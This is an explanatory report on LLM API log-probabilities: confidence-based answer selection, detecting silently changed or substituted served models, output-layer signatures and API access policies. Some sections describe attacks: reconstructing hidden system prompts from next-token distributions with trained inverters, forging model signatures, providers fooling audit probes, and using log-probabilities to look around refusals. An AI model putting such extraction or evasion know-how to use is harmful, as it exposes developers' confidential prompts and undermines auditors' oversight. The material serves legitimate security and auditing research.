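Other researchers have found smaller benefits. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question, and DeepConf-style scores barely changed the majority vote except when the vote included only the top 10 per cent of traces. That left about 13 traces, compared with about 51 in the original experiments, so the paper doesn't treat its weaker results as evidence against the idea. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf to agents that carry out tasks on websites. The best version succeeded on 43.8 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 43.2 per cent for majority voting.

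*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. Mallappa used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems, then measured how often a correct trace scored above an incorrect one for the same problem. The table shows the results, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
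| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The lowest window's confidence mostly reflected trace length, and shorter traces are more often right. A longer trace has more windows, so its minimum is lower even if the model is no less certain overall. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly. Mallappa shuffled the tokens within long MATH500 traces, which removes the drift. The minimum then fell by only 0.15 as a trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, compared with 0.74 before shuffling.

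Early stopping didn't help either. With half the compute of 16 full traces, generating fewer traces gave 90.0 per cent accuracy on MATH500, compared with 88.4 per cent for the best rule that stopped traces by confidence. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at moderate compute budgets.

These tests were poorly suited to showing a benefit. At least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5 per cent of the MATH500 problems, and majority voting already scored 92.0 per cent, so a perfect selector could have added only half a percentage point. Many traces were also shorter than one window. Fu and colleagues used larger models on harder problems, where length may predict correctness less well. But their main experiments don't compare DeepConf with choosing the shortest traces, so it's unclear from them how much of its benefit comes from length.

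DeepConf needs top-k lists from the model that writes the reasoning, whereas a cascade can work with a closed model by scoring a different one. It needs a list at every position of the reasoning, because a list for the final answer alone would miss the windows where confidence drops. To stop a trace early, the user must also receive these lists while the model is still writing. If the reasoning is hidden, a user can still vote on the final answers and stop sampling once the answers agree. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* takes a similar approach for models without log-probabilities, using the spread of votes to decide when a further model call should settle a disagreement.

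## Identifying the served model and recovering hidden prompts

A customer who uses a model through an API cannot see which weights produce the answers. The provider may fine-tune the model, round its weights to save memory or replace it with a smaller one, all under the same name. Each of these changes shifts the next-token distribution, so a customer who records log-probabilities can detect them. The distribution also depends on every word of the prompt, so log-probabilities can help expose instructions that the provider or another developer has hidden from users.

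### Detecting a change from one token

Chauvin and colleagues call their method logprob tracking. The customer sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with its top-k list. They make this call ten times, and ten more times at a later date. Identical calls return slightly different values, so comparing two single lists would cause constant false alarms. Instead, the customer averages each token's log-probability over each batch of ten and computes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

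$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens across all the lists. A token missing from a list gets the lowest value on that list, which is the highest value it could have had.

Suppose "clear" averages −0.440 in the first batch and −0.500 in the second, while "grey" averages −1.440 and −1.320. *S* is then (0.06 + 0.12)/2, or 0.09. To test whether noise could explain this, the customer pools the 20 lists, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes *S*. If nothing has changed, the real split should give an *S* similar to those from the random splits. If only one random split in a thousand gives an *S* of 0.09 or more, noise is an unlikely explanation.

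The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Chauvin and colleagues count all of these as changes, since any of them can affect a customer's results.

The method's sensitivity was tested on 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The alterations were fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 conversations, removing some of the weights, or adding random noise to them. The test prompts were also mixed with unrelated requests to imitate the noise of a commercial service. The method was compared with two tests that use only text: one measures accuracy on 100 algebra questions, and the other, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares samples of longer answers.

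The table shows how well each test separated changed models from unchanged ones, measured by AUROC. The yearly cost assumes GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt every hour.

| Test | Prompts | AUROC | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
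| Model Equality Testing | 25 text passages | 0.670 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two tests overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. It also reliably detected when one weight in 1,024 was missing, whereas the algebra test required one in 16 to be missing and Model Equality Testing required half. It even detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

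All three tests performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. On one model, a step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment did not cover quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), which is an obvious way for a provider to save money.

### Suspected changes on commercial services

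Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 to 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24. Because they could not check their findings, they used a strict rule and reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

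The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, although the average rate would have produced about six over the same period. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, so publishing a model's weights does not ensure that a provider will serve the same version from month to month.

No provider confirmed a change. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply to questions about earlier findings, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been harmless. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the listed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change to the tokenizer.

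The strict rule probably missed many small changes, because an *S* of 1.0 means that the listed log-probabilities moved by a whole unit on average. Rounding weights to 8 bits may shift the logits by less, so the rule might not catch it.

A provider could also evade the test by recognising the prompt "x" and answering it with the old model. The customer could then vary the prompt, since prompts of up to 33 tokens worked about equally well. A minimum output length would make the test more expensive, though still cheap. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At that length, the yearly cost would rise from $0.14 to about $1.70.

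### Comparing a model with a reference

Tracking can show that a model has changed, but not that it was the advertised model to begin with. To verify that, the customer needs a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model.

Model Equality Testing compares the API with the reference using text alone. The customer collects about ten answers from each to each of 25 prompts, then counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt share a token. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 9. If randomly splitting the pooled answers rarely produces such a gap, the two sources probably serve different distributions. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, Gao and colleagues found a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across quantised and watermarked models.

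"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 whose outputs differed from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The outputs of its Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. This doesn't prove that Perplexity used another model, because its answers were less varied than those from the original weights, and a different sampling setting could cause that. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Co-author Percy Liang disclosed in the paper that he co-founded Together.

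A dishonest provider can defeat text-based tests fairly easily. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right only about half the time. Benchmark scores were also generally too close to separate the two. When the provider sent only a fifth of queries to an 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution no more often than its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit versions less than 20 per cent of the time even when they answered every query. This is far below Gao and colleagues' median, which also covers watermarks and 4-bit weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of queries that go to a substitute when a provider mixes models.

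Log-probabilities are harder to imitate because they are much more sensitive to the weights. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, but not accurate enough to establish which model is being served. The values varied between types of processor and versions of the serving software, so a customer has to allow for some difference. A provider can also refuse to return log-probabilities, or send suspected audit queries to the genuine model.

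They add that log-probability checks cannot work for closed models because the customer has no weights to compare with, but a customer who buys a closed model from a reseller can use the official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this kind of comparison using text from unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. On two benchmarks, one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's. If both services return top-k lists, a customer could make the same comparison with logprob tracking for a fraction of a cent.

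Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware that certifies which weights it is running more promising against a determined provider. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent, but the provider has to agree to install it.

Log-probabilities can also reveal a watermark. One common type raises the logits of a set of tokens, which changes at each position, so that a detector can later recognise the text. Gao and colleagues tested a version that adds 2.5 to these logits. If it raised "grey" but not "clear" in the four-token example, "clear" would go from leading by 1 to trailing by 1.5. Detecting the watermark from text takes many tokens because each one is weak evidence. Comparing a top-k list with one from an unmarked reference could reveal it in a few calls, if the API computes the list after adding the watermark. The same lists might help someone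 work out which tokens the watermark raises and then remove or imitate it.

### The output layer as a signature

A model's output layer confines its logit vectors to a small subspace. A verifier can therefore identify the model without a second set of samples, by checking whether a vector lies in that subspace. However, anyone who has measured the subspace through an API can invent vectors that pass the check.

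*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter check. In nearly all current models, the internal vectors have a fixed length, so the logit vectors lie on an ellipsoid. The verifier checks whether a logit vector lies on a model's ellipsoid by reversing the output layer's calculation and measuring the length of the result.

In the earlier toy model with five tokens, the logits of "clear" and "grey" are the two numbers in the internal vector. Suppose the model always rescales this vector to a length of 1. Logits from the vector (0.6, 0.8) pass the check, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A forger who knows only the subspace might submit logits that correspond to (0.9, 0.8), which fail because that vector has a length of 1.20.

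Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipsoid check on four open-weight models. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, which forges the simpler signature. The outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to any other model's. The check even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 7B from the last checkpoint saved before it.

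The verifier needs the parameters of the model's last layers, but not the prompt or the other weights. They also need log-probabilities at one position for at least as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. A top-20 list is far too short to confirm a match, though it can sometimes rule a model out, because some combinations of values cannot occur on the ellipsoid. Assembling a long enough vector with logit bias would take thousands of calls, so in practice the provider would have to supply it.

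To forge a new vector without the weights, an attacker would have to work out the ellipsoid from genuine outputs. For a hidden dimension of *d*, this takes about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 vectors, which is five for the toy model and 1.2 million for OpenAI's small babbage-002. Collecting them for babbage-002 would cost about $1,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimate a cost of up to $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The attacker would then have to fit the ellipsoid, which they estimate would take thousands of years for a model of that size, though they warn against relying on the exact figure because they extrapolated it from models with at most 256 dimensions. A faster algorithm could remove much of the protection, since the difficulty grows only as a power of *d*, much more slowly than the difficulty of breaking a good cipher grows with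 key length.

An attacker can avoid the problem by saving many genuine output vectors and arranging them so that their most likely tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. Each vector would pass the check. One defence is to record every output, which could be very expensive. Another is to reconstruct the preceding text from each vector and see whether it matches the rest of the sequence.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the law could require providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful output. But anyone who can check the signature can also forge it, because both tasks require the ellipsoid, so a court would have to trust the third party not to fabricate evidence.

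### Reconstructing a prompt from probabilities

The text before a given position affects the probability of every token in the vocabulary, even very unlikely ones. *Language Model Inversion* demonstrated this by replacing one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Further into the passage, the change barely affected the probabilities of likely next tokens, but it still altered the exact probabilities of unlikely ones.

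An attacker can use these traces to recover a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In the paper, an inverter model with 222 million parameters was trained on more than two million prompts of up to 64 tokens. For each prompt, the inverter received Llama-2 7B's full next-token distribution and learned to reconstruct the prompt from it.

The inverter recovered 26.6 per cent of new prompts of the same kind exactly. Its average token F1, which measures how much the tokens of the original and the reconstruction overlap, was 78 out of 100. For the chat version of the model, the figures were 23.4 per cent and 76. An inverter that saw only the chat model's text recovered no prompts exactly and had a token F1 of 65. Asking the chat model to reveal its prompt never produced an exact copy either.

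The reconstructions usually kept the subject and structure of a prompt but often lost the names. For example, a question about the "Charles 'Chick' Evans Memorial Scholarship" became one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". The method may therefore be better at recovering the gist of an instruction than personal details.

When the paper replaced part of the distribution with an average value, recovery was poor unless the inverter still had almost all 32,000 probabilities. The most likely tokens were more useful than the same number of random or unlikely ones, but a short list of them was not nearly enough.

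*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, by Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, shows that much of this difficulty came from the inverter's design. Because a model computes its logits from a much shorter internal vector, the values for about 4,200 randomly chosen tokens can replace the full distribution for Llama 2 7B. This smaller input leaves room for their method, PILS, to use the distributions at many positions in the model's answer. Later positions help because the model tends to repeat or paraphrase its prompt as it writes.

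The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The code prompts and conversations differ from the training data.

| Method | Information used | General instructions | Code prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inverter | Full distribution, one position | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Later text-only inverter | Generated text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS | About 4,200 tokens, one position | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
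| PILS | About 4,200 tokens, 16 positions | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS | About 4,200 tokens, 64 positions | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The increase from 17 to 60 per cent highlighted in the paper's abstract is PILS's gain over the text-only inverter on code prompts. Compared with the original inverter, which also used probabilities, the increase is from 8.2 to 60.5 per cent. PILS did worse on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, recovering at most 32.6 per cent of the general instructions.

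Real system prompts were much harder to recover. PILS had a token F1 of 38 on one collection and 34 on another, which rose to 51 and 44 after further training on 50 examples from each. It also worked badly on models other than the one it was trained on. On general instructions to Mistral 7B, its token F1 was 38, compared with 61 for the text-only inverter.

An attacker therefore needs an inverter trained for the target model. The training set for 16 positions contained about 130 billion log-probabilities, which would be impractical to collect through a commercial API. The danger is greatest for a developer who puts a secret prompt in front of an open-weight model, because an attacker can run the same model to train the inverter. Even then, the attack works only if the developer's application gives users log-probabilities or control over logit bias.

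*Language Model Inversion* says that the only foolproof defence is to return only text and fix the temperature at 0. This is not sufficient if users can still set a logit bias, because the paper's own search method recovers probabilities under those conditions. The text alone may also reveal part of the prompt, as the text-only inverter shows.

The PILS paper notes that removing logit bias would stop the method, which reconstructs prompts from thousands of values per position. Removing it would also prevent customers from assembling the long vectors needed to check a signature. Customers could still check for changes with logprob tracking, which needs only the ordinary top-k list.

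## What providers offer and what they have withdrawn

These methods require log-probabilities, which many of the strongest models no longer return. OpenAI does not return them when a model reasons before answering. Google promoted them in 2025 but has stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic has never offered them. The companies have said little about why, and users often noticed a change only when their programs stopped working.

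### OpenAI since 2023

OpenAI withdrew prompt log-probabilities first. Its model text-davinci-003 returned them through the echo parameter. In late 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting echo together with log-probabilities on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, its recommended replacement for text-davinci-003, which it shut down in January 2024. In December 2023, OpenAI added top-k lists to its chat interface, but only for generated tokens and with at most five entries.

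After Carlini and colleagues reported that they could extract a model's output layer by combining these lists with logit bias, the bias stopped affecting the returned list. This change was in place by March 2024. OpenAI has since lengthened the list from five tokens to 20, which suggests that it didn't regard the list alone as a serious risk.

OpenAI restricted log-probabilities more broadly in its reasoning models. It released the first, o1-preview, without them in September 2024. GPT-5 and its smaller versions, released in August 2025, also lacked them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

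The refusal also covered a chat model with no reasoning setting. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but not a request for log-probabilities. This was an odd choice if OpenAI wanted to protect the output layer, because a user can still search for logits with the bias alone, whereas the list of log-probabilities alone is not enough to recover the hidden dimension.

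OpenAI partly reversed the policy in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which lets developers turn reasoning off by setting its effort to "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, only at that setting do GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept requests that ask for log-probabilities or set the temperature or top_p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. At any other effort, such requests return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* repeats the rule for GPT-5.4. For developers who want similar results with reasoning on, it suggests adjusting the reasoning effort, the level of detail or the maximum length of the output, none of which gives a measure of confidence.

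GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have reasoning off by default, so a program could request log-probabilities without setting a reasoning level. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, uses medium reasoning effort by default. If GPT-5.5 also provides log-probabilities only with reasoning off, the same program would fail after an upgrade until its developer explicitly turned reasoning off.

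### Faults that looked like a withdrawal

Even with reasoning off, users had trouble getting the lists in early 2026. The forum thread on GPT-5.2 began when a user's requests, which had worked until a few days earlier, started producing server errors. Another user then tested four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five tokens per position, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 worked for one token but failed when the user requested more.

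A developer in this position can still get the log-probability of each token the model generated. The developer can use these values to compute a length-normalised score for choosing which queries to escalate in a cascade, but cannot compare the probabilities of several labels or compute an expected rating from them.

The errors looked more like a fault than a policy. When OpenAI forbids a request, the user normally learns this from the API's error message, but these requests produced a general failure message with a suggestion to try again. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini on 17 March 2026, so some of the problems lasted at least until then. OpenAI did not list the fault or a repair among its API changes between mid-January and early August.

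In experiments published in September 2026, Hsiao received log-probabilities for at most five tokens per position from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This doesn't necessarily contradict the successful request for 20, because OpenAI's API may return fewer tokens than the user requests. Developers who need a longer list therefore need to count the entries they receive.

### The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Developers can turn off its reasoning, but the part of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* on GPT-5.6 has no rule about log-probabilities.

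For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, always reason, so they have no setting that returns log-probabilities. Developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The instruction implies that these models then return log-probabilities, but OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

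OpenAI warns in its API reference that support for parameters can vary, especially for newer reasoning models. A developer could still easily get the wrong impression, because the same page lists the log-probability and logit-bias parameters without restricting them to particular models and gives gpt-6-astra as an example of a model the interface serves. The only reliable check is to send a request to the exact model and setting the developer plans to use.

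Access is also shrinking as OpenAI retires older models. It plans to shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have no announced shutdown date. These four are older and weaker than the GPT-6 models, but developers can use them without turning off reasoning.

### Google's reversal

Google's support for log-probabilities was uneven from the start. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini 1.5 Flash user reported reaching a daily limit after three requests. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected the logprobs parameter when called through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface.

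Log-probabilities became generally available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, on 9 June 2025, according to the *Vertex AI release notes*. General availability usually means that a company considers a feature ready for commercial use, so log-probabilities appeared to be permanent.

Five weeks later, Dong (2025), a Google engineer, published *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide to using them. It explains how to request between one and 20 alternatives per position. In one example, Gemini classifies a lukewarm restaurant review as "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of about 0.98. Dong recommended sending a classification to a human when the top two labels have similar probabilities, and accepting it automatically when the probability exceeds a threshold such as 90 per cent.

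The lists show which tokens the model gave high probability, but not why, so Dong's further claim that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box" is an overstatement. The guide's examples use Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that Google could return log-probabilities from models capable of reasoning.

On about 24 October 2025, users of the Gemini API, Google's other main interface for developers, began getting errors when they requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several wrote that code that had worked the day before now failed, and none had found an announcement. One user could still get log-probabilities by sending the same kind of request to Vertex AI. Another, who had relied on the feature for almost a year, complained that Google had repeatedly moved it between interfaces.

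Vertex AI then stopped returning log-probabilities for newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported in 2026 that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail. A second user reported the same problem and said Gemini 2.5 had stopped working too. The Gemini 2.5 failure may have been temporary, because J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked.

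J_Kvt asked whether the lack of logprobs on newer models was a bug or a decision. A reply in August 2026 called it "WAI" ("working as intended") and stated that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply is good evidence that Google made the change on purpose, since it matches what users saw on several models. But a forum reply is a weaker commitment than official documentation, and this one gave no reason for the change and didn't answer the question about future models.

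Google has also restricted other settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature the developer sets. This makes repeated sampling, the main substitute for log-probabilities, less reliable, because the developer can't set the temperature to 1. The API doesn't reject the setting, so a developer may not realise that it had no effect.

### Other companies and open models

Anthropic's API for its Claude models returns text without log-probabilities and has no logit-bias parameter. Mistral's chat interface also lacked both features in 2025, although anyone can run the company's open-weight models and read the full next-token distribution.

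DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, under a licence that permits distillation, but its own API returned an error when a user requested log-probabilities from that model. DeepSeek must have had some reason for withholding them other than keeping R1's output layer secret, because anyone could download that layer with the rest of the weights.

Companies that host open-weight models are more likely to return log-probabilities. The endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored in 2025 included services from Fireworks, Lambda, Nebius and Chutes, as well as xAI, which develops its own models. But companies often serve open models without log-probabilities. In December 2025, a survey of the marketplace OpenRouter found that only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints, or 23 per cent, returned them. The survey gave every endpoint equal weight regardless of usage, so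 the share of queries for which users could get log-probabilities may have been quite different.

The table summarises the position in October 2026, except where it gives another date.

| Provider and model | Log-probabilities | Longest list | Logit bias | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | Unclear | Always on |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Implied when reasoning is off | Unclear | Unclear | Optional |
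| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Optional |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | When reasoning is off | 5 in most tests | Unclear | Optional |
| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | – | No | Always on |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 | Yes, but it doesn't change the list | None |
| Google: Gemini 3 models | No, according to a forum reply | – | No | On |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions | 20 | No | Optional |
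| Anthropic: Claude | No | – | No | Optional on many models |
| DeepSeek: R1 on its own API (2025) | No | – | No | Always on |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Some endpoints | Often 5, 8 or 20 | Varies | Varies |

### Why providers might withhold them

Model extraction is the best-documented reason for any of these changes. Carlini and colleagues state that OpenAI and Google modified their APIs in response to their attack. But the attack explains only the restriction on combining logit bias with the list of top-k log-probabilities, since a provider could protect the output layer and still return the list alone. Keeping any one model's dimensions secret also matters less over time. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which it later scheduled for shutdown in September 2026.

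Unauthorised distillation is a more current concern. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. These claims come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

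The campaigns against Claude must have used text, because Anthropic's API returns nothing else. The campaign that Google described also sought written reasoning. Withholding log-probabilities would not have stopped these campaigns, but it may still make some copying harder, particularly of short classifications.

The wish to hide chains of thought probably explains more. When OpenAI introduced o1, it gave three reasons for not showing users the raw chain: competitive advantage, user experience, and the option to monitor the chain for misbehaviour. An API that hides the chain must also withhold its log-probability lists, because each list would normally include the token the model wrote. OpenAI's current rule fits this explanation well, since log-probabilities become available when a developer turns reasoning off and there is no chain to hide.

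A provider could hide the chain of thought and return top-k lists only for the final answer, but someone might then be able to reconstruct part of the chain from those lists, as researchers have done with hidden prompts. The known methods need far more values than a top-20 list contains, and no published experiment has recovered a long chain from such lists, so the risk is speculative. Much of the benefit is also speculative, because the final token's probability may be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. A provider could reasonably decide that this probability would mislead more customers than it helped.

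Hidden reasoning can't explain every refusal, since DeepSeek shows R1's chain to users and still withholds its log-probabilities. The engineering work involved may be part of the reason. To return 20 tokens for each position of a 2,000-token answer, the provider has to collect, briefly store and transmit 40,000 entries. It also has to keep the feature working each time it changes its serving software, and the errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 show that the feature can break. A company may not consider this work worthwhile if few customers request log-probabilities.

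Google has given one explanation of this kind. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, asked why a newer Google interface had no log-probability setting. The reply was that Google had simplified the interface by removing "candidates", the alternative answers that the older one could return, and returning only the best answer. The older interface stored log-probabilities inside each candidate, as Dong's code shows, so removing candidates also removed the place where they were stored. But Google could have attached a list to the single remaining answer, so the reply only partly explains why it dropped the feature.

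OpenAI treats log-probabilities, temperature and top_p alike, possibly because it wants reasoning models to run only with the sampling settings it has tested. The decision could also be a security measure, since Carlini and colleagues warned that an unrestricted temperature might leak information about logits. Providers have another reason to be cautious about log-probabilities, because people can use them to look for ways around a model's refusals.

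### Access for auditors and researchers

A provider can give different customers different levels of access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) argues that commercial APIs don't meet the needs of many outside researchers. It proposes separate research interfaces that would give approved users more control and more information, including a model's output probabilities.

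*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds partial information such as token probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights. The paper argues that white-box access allows stronger tests and gives better evidence about why a model fails. On this view, log-probabilities are better than text alone but cannot adequately replace the weights.

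Log-probabilities would be most useful to an auditor looking for rare behaviour. Suppose a model without reasoning gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 runs. An auditor with text-only access needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With prompt log-probabilities, the auditor can submit the answer and read its probability from a single call. That call covers only one exact wording, so the result is a minimum for the probability of the answer in any wording. The auditor would have to score many wordings for a good estimate, but even several hundred calls would cost far less than 30,000 full answers.

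An auditor could also use an ordinary top-k list to check that customers receive the same model that is being evaluated. Chauvin and colleagues' method does this for a fraction of a cent. The check would be especially useful after an audit, when the provider might fine-tune the model or replace it with a cheaper version.

The benefit is smaller for reasoning models, because prompt log-probabilities measure an answer's probability given only one chain of thought at a time. An auditor would also need to see the chains and would still have to sample many of them.

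The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, the code asks signatories to give independent evaluators adequate free access to the model's most capable versions, its chains of thought, and the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. The code makes an exception for models that are similar to ones already shown to be safe. That list does not include log-probabilities, although the general requirement for adequate access could cover them.

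Providers have reasonable objections to a special tier. They would have to decide who qualifies, maintain an interface that few people use and accept that someone might steal an auditor's account. Prompt log-probabilities would also reopen a route to extraction, because a user could rebuild full distributions with them.

A provider could reduce this last risk without making the access much less useful. Extraction takes thousands of alternative continuations of the same text, which an auditor rarely needs, so the provider could limit how many continuations of one text each auditor may score and combine the records of auditors who work together. Casper and colleagues also suggest legal agreements and secure facilities for more sensitive access. Those measures are expensive, but an auditor who needs only a top-k list without logit bias would not need a secure facility, since OpenAI sells the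 same access to any GPT-4.1 customer.
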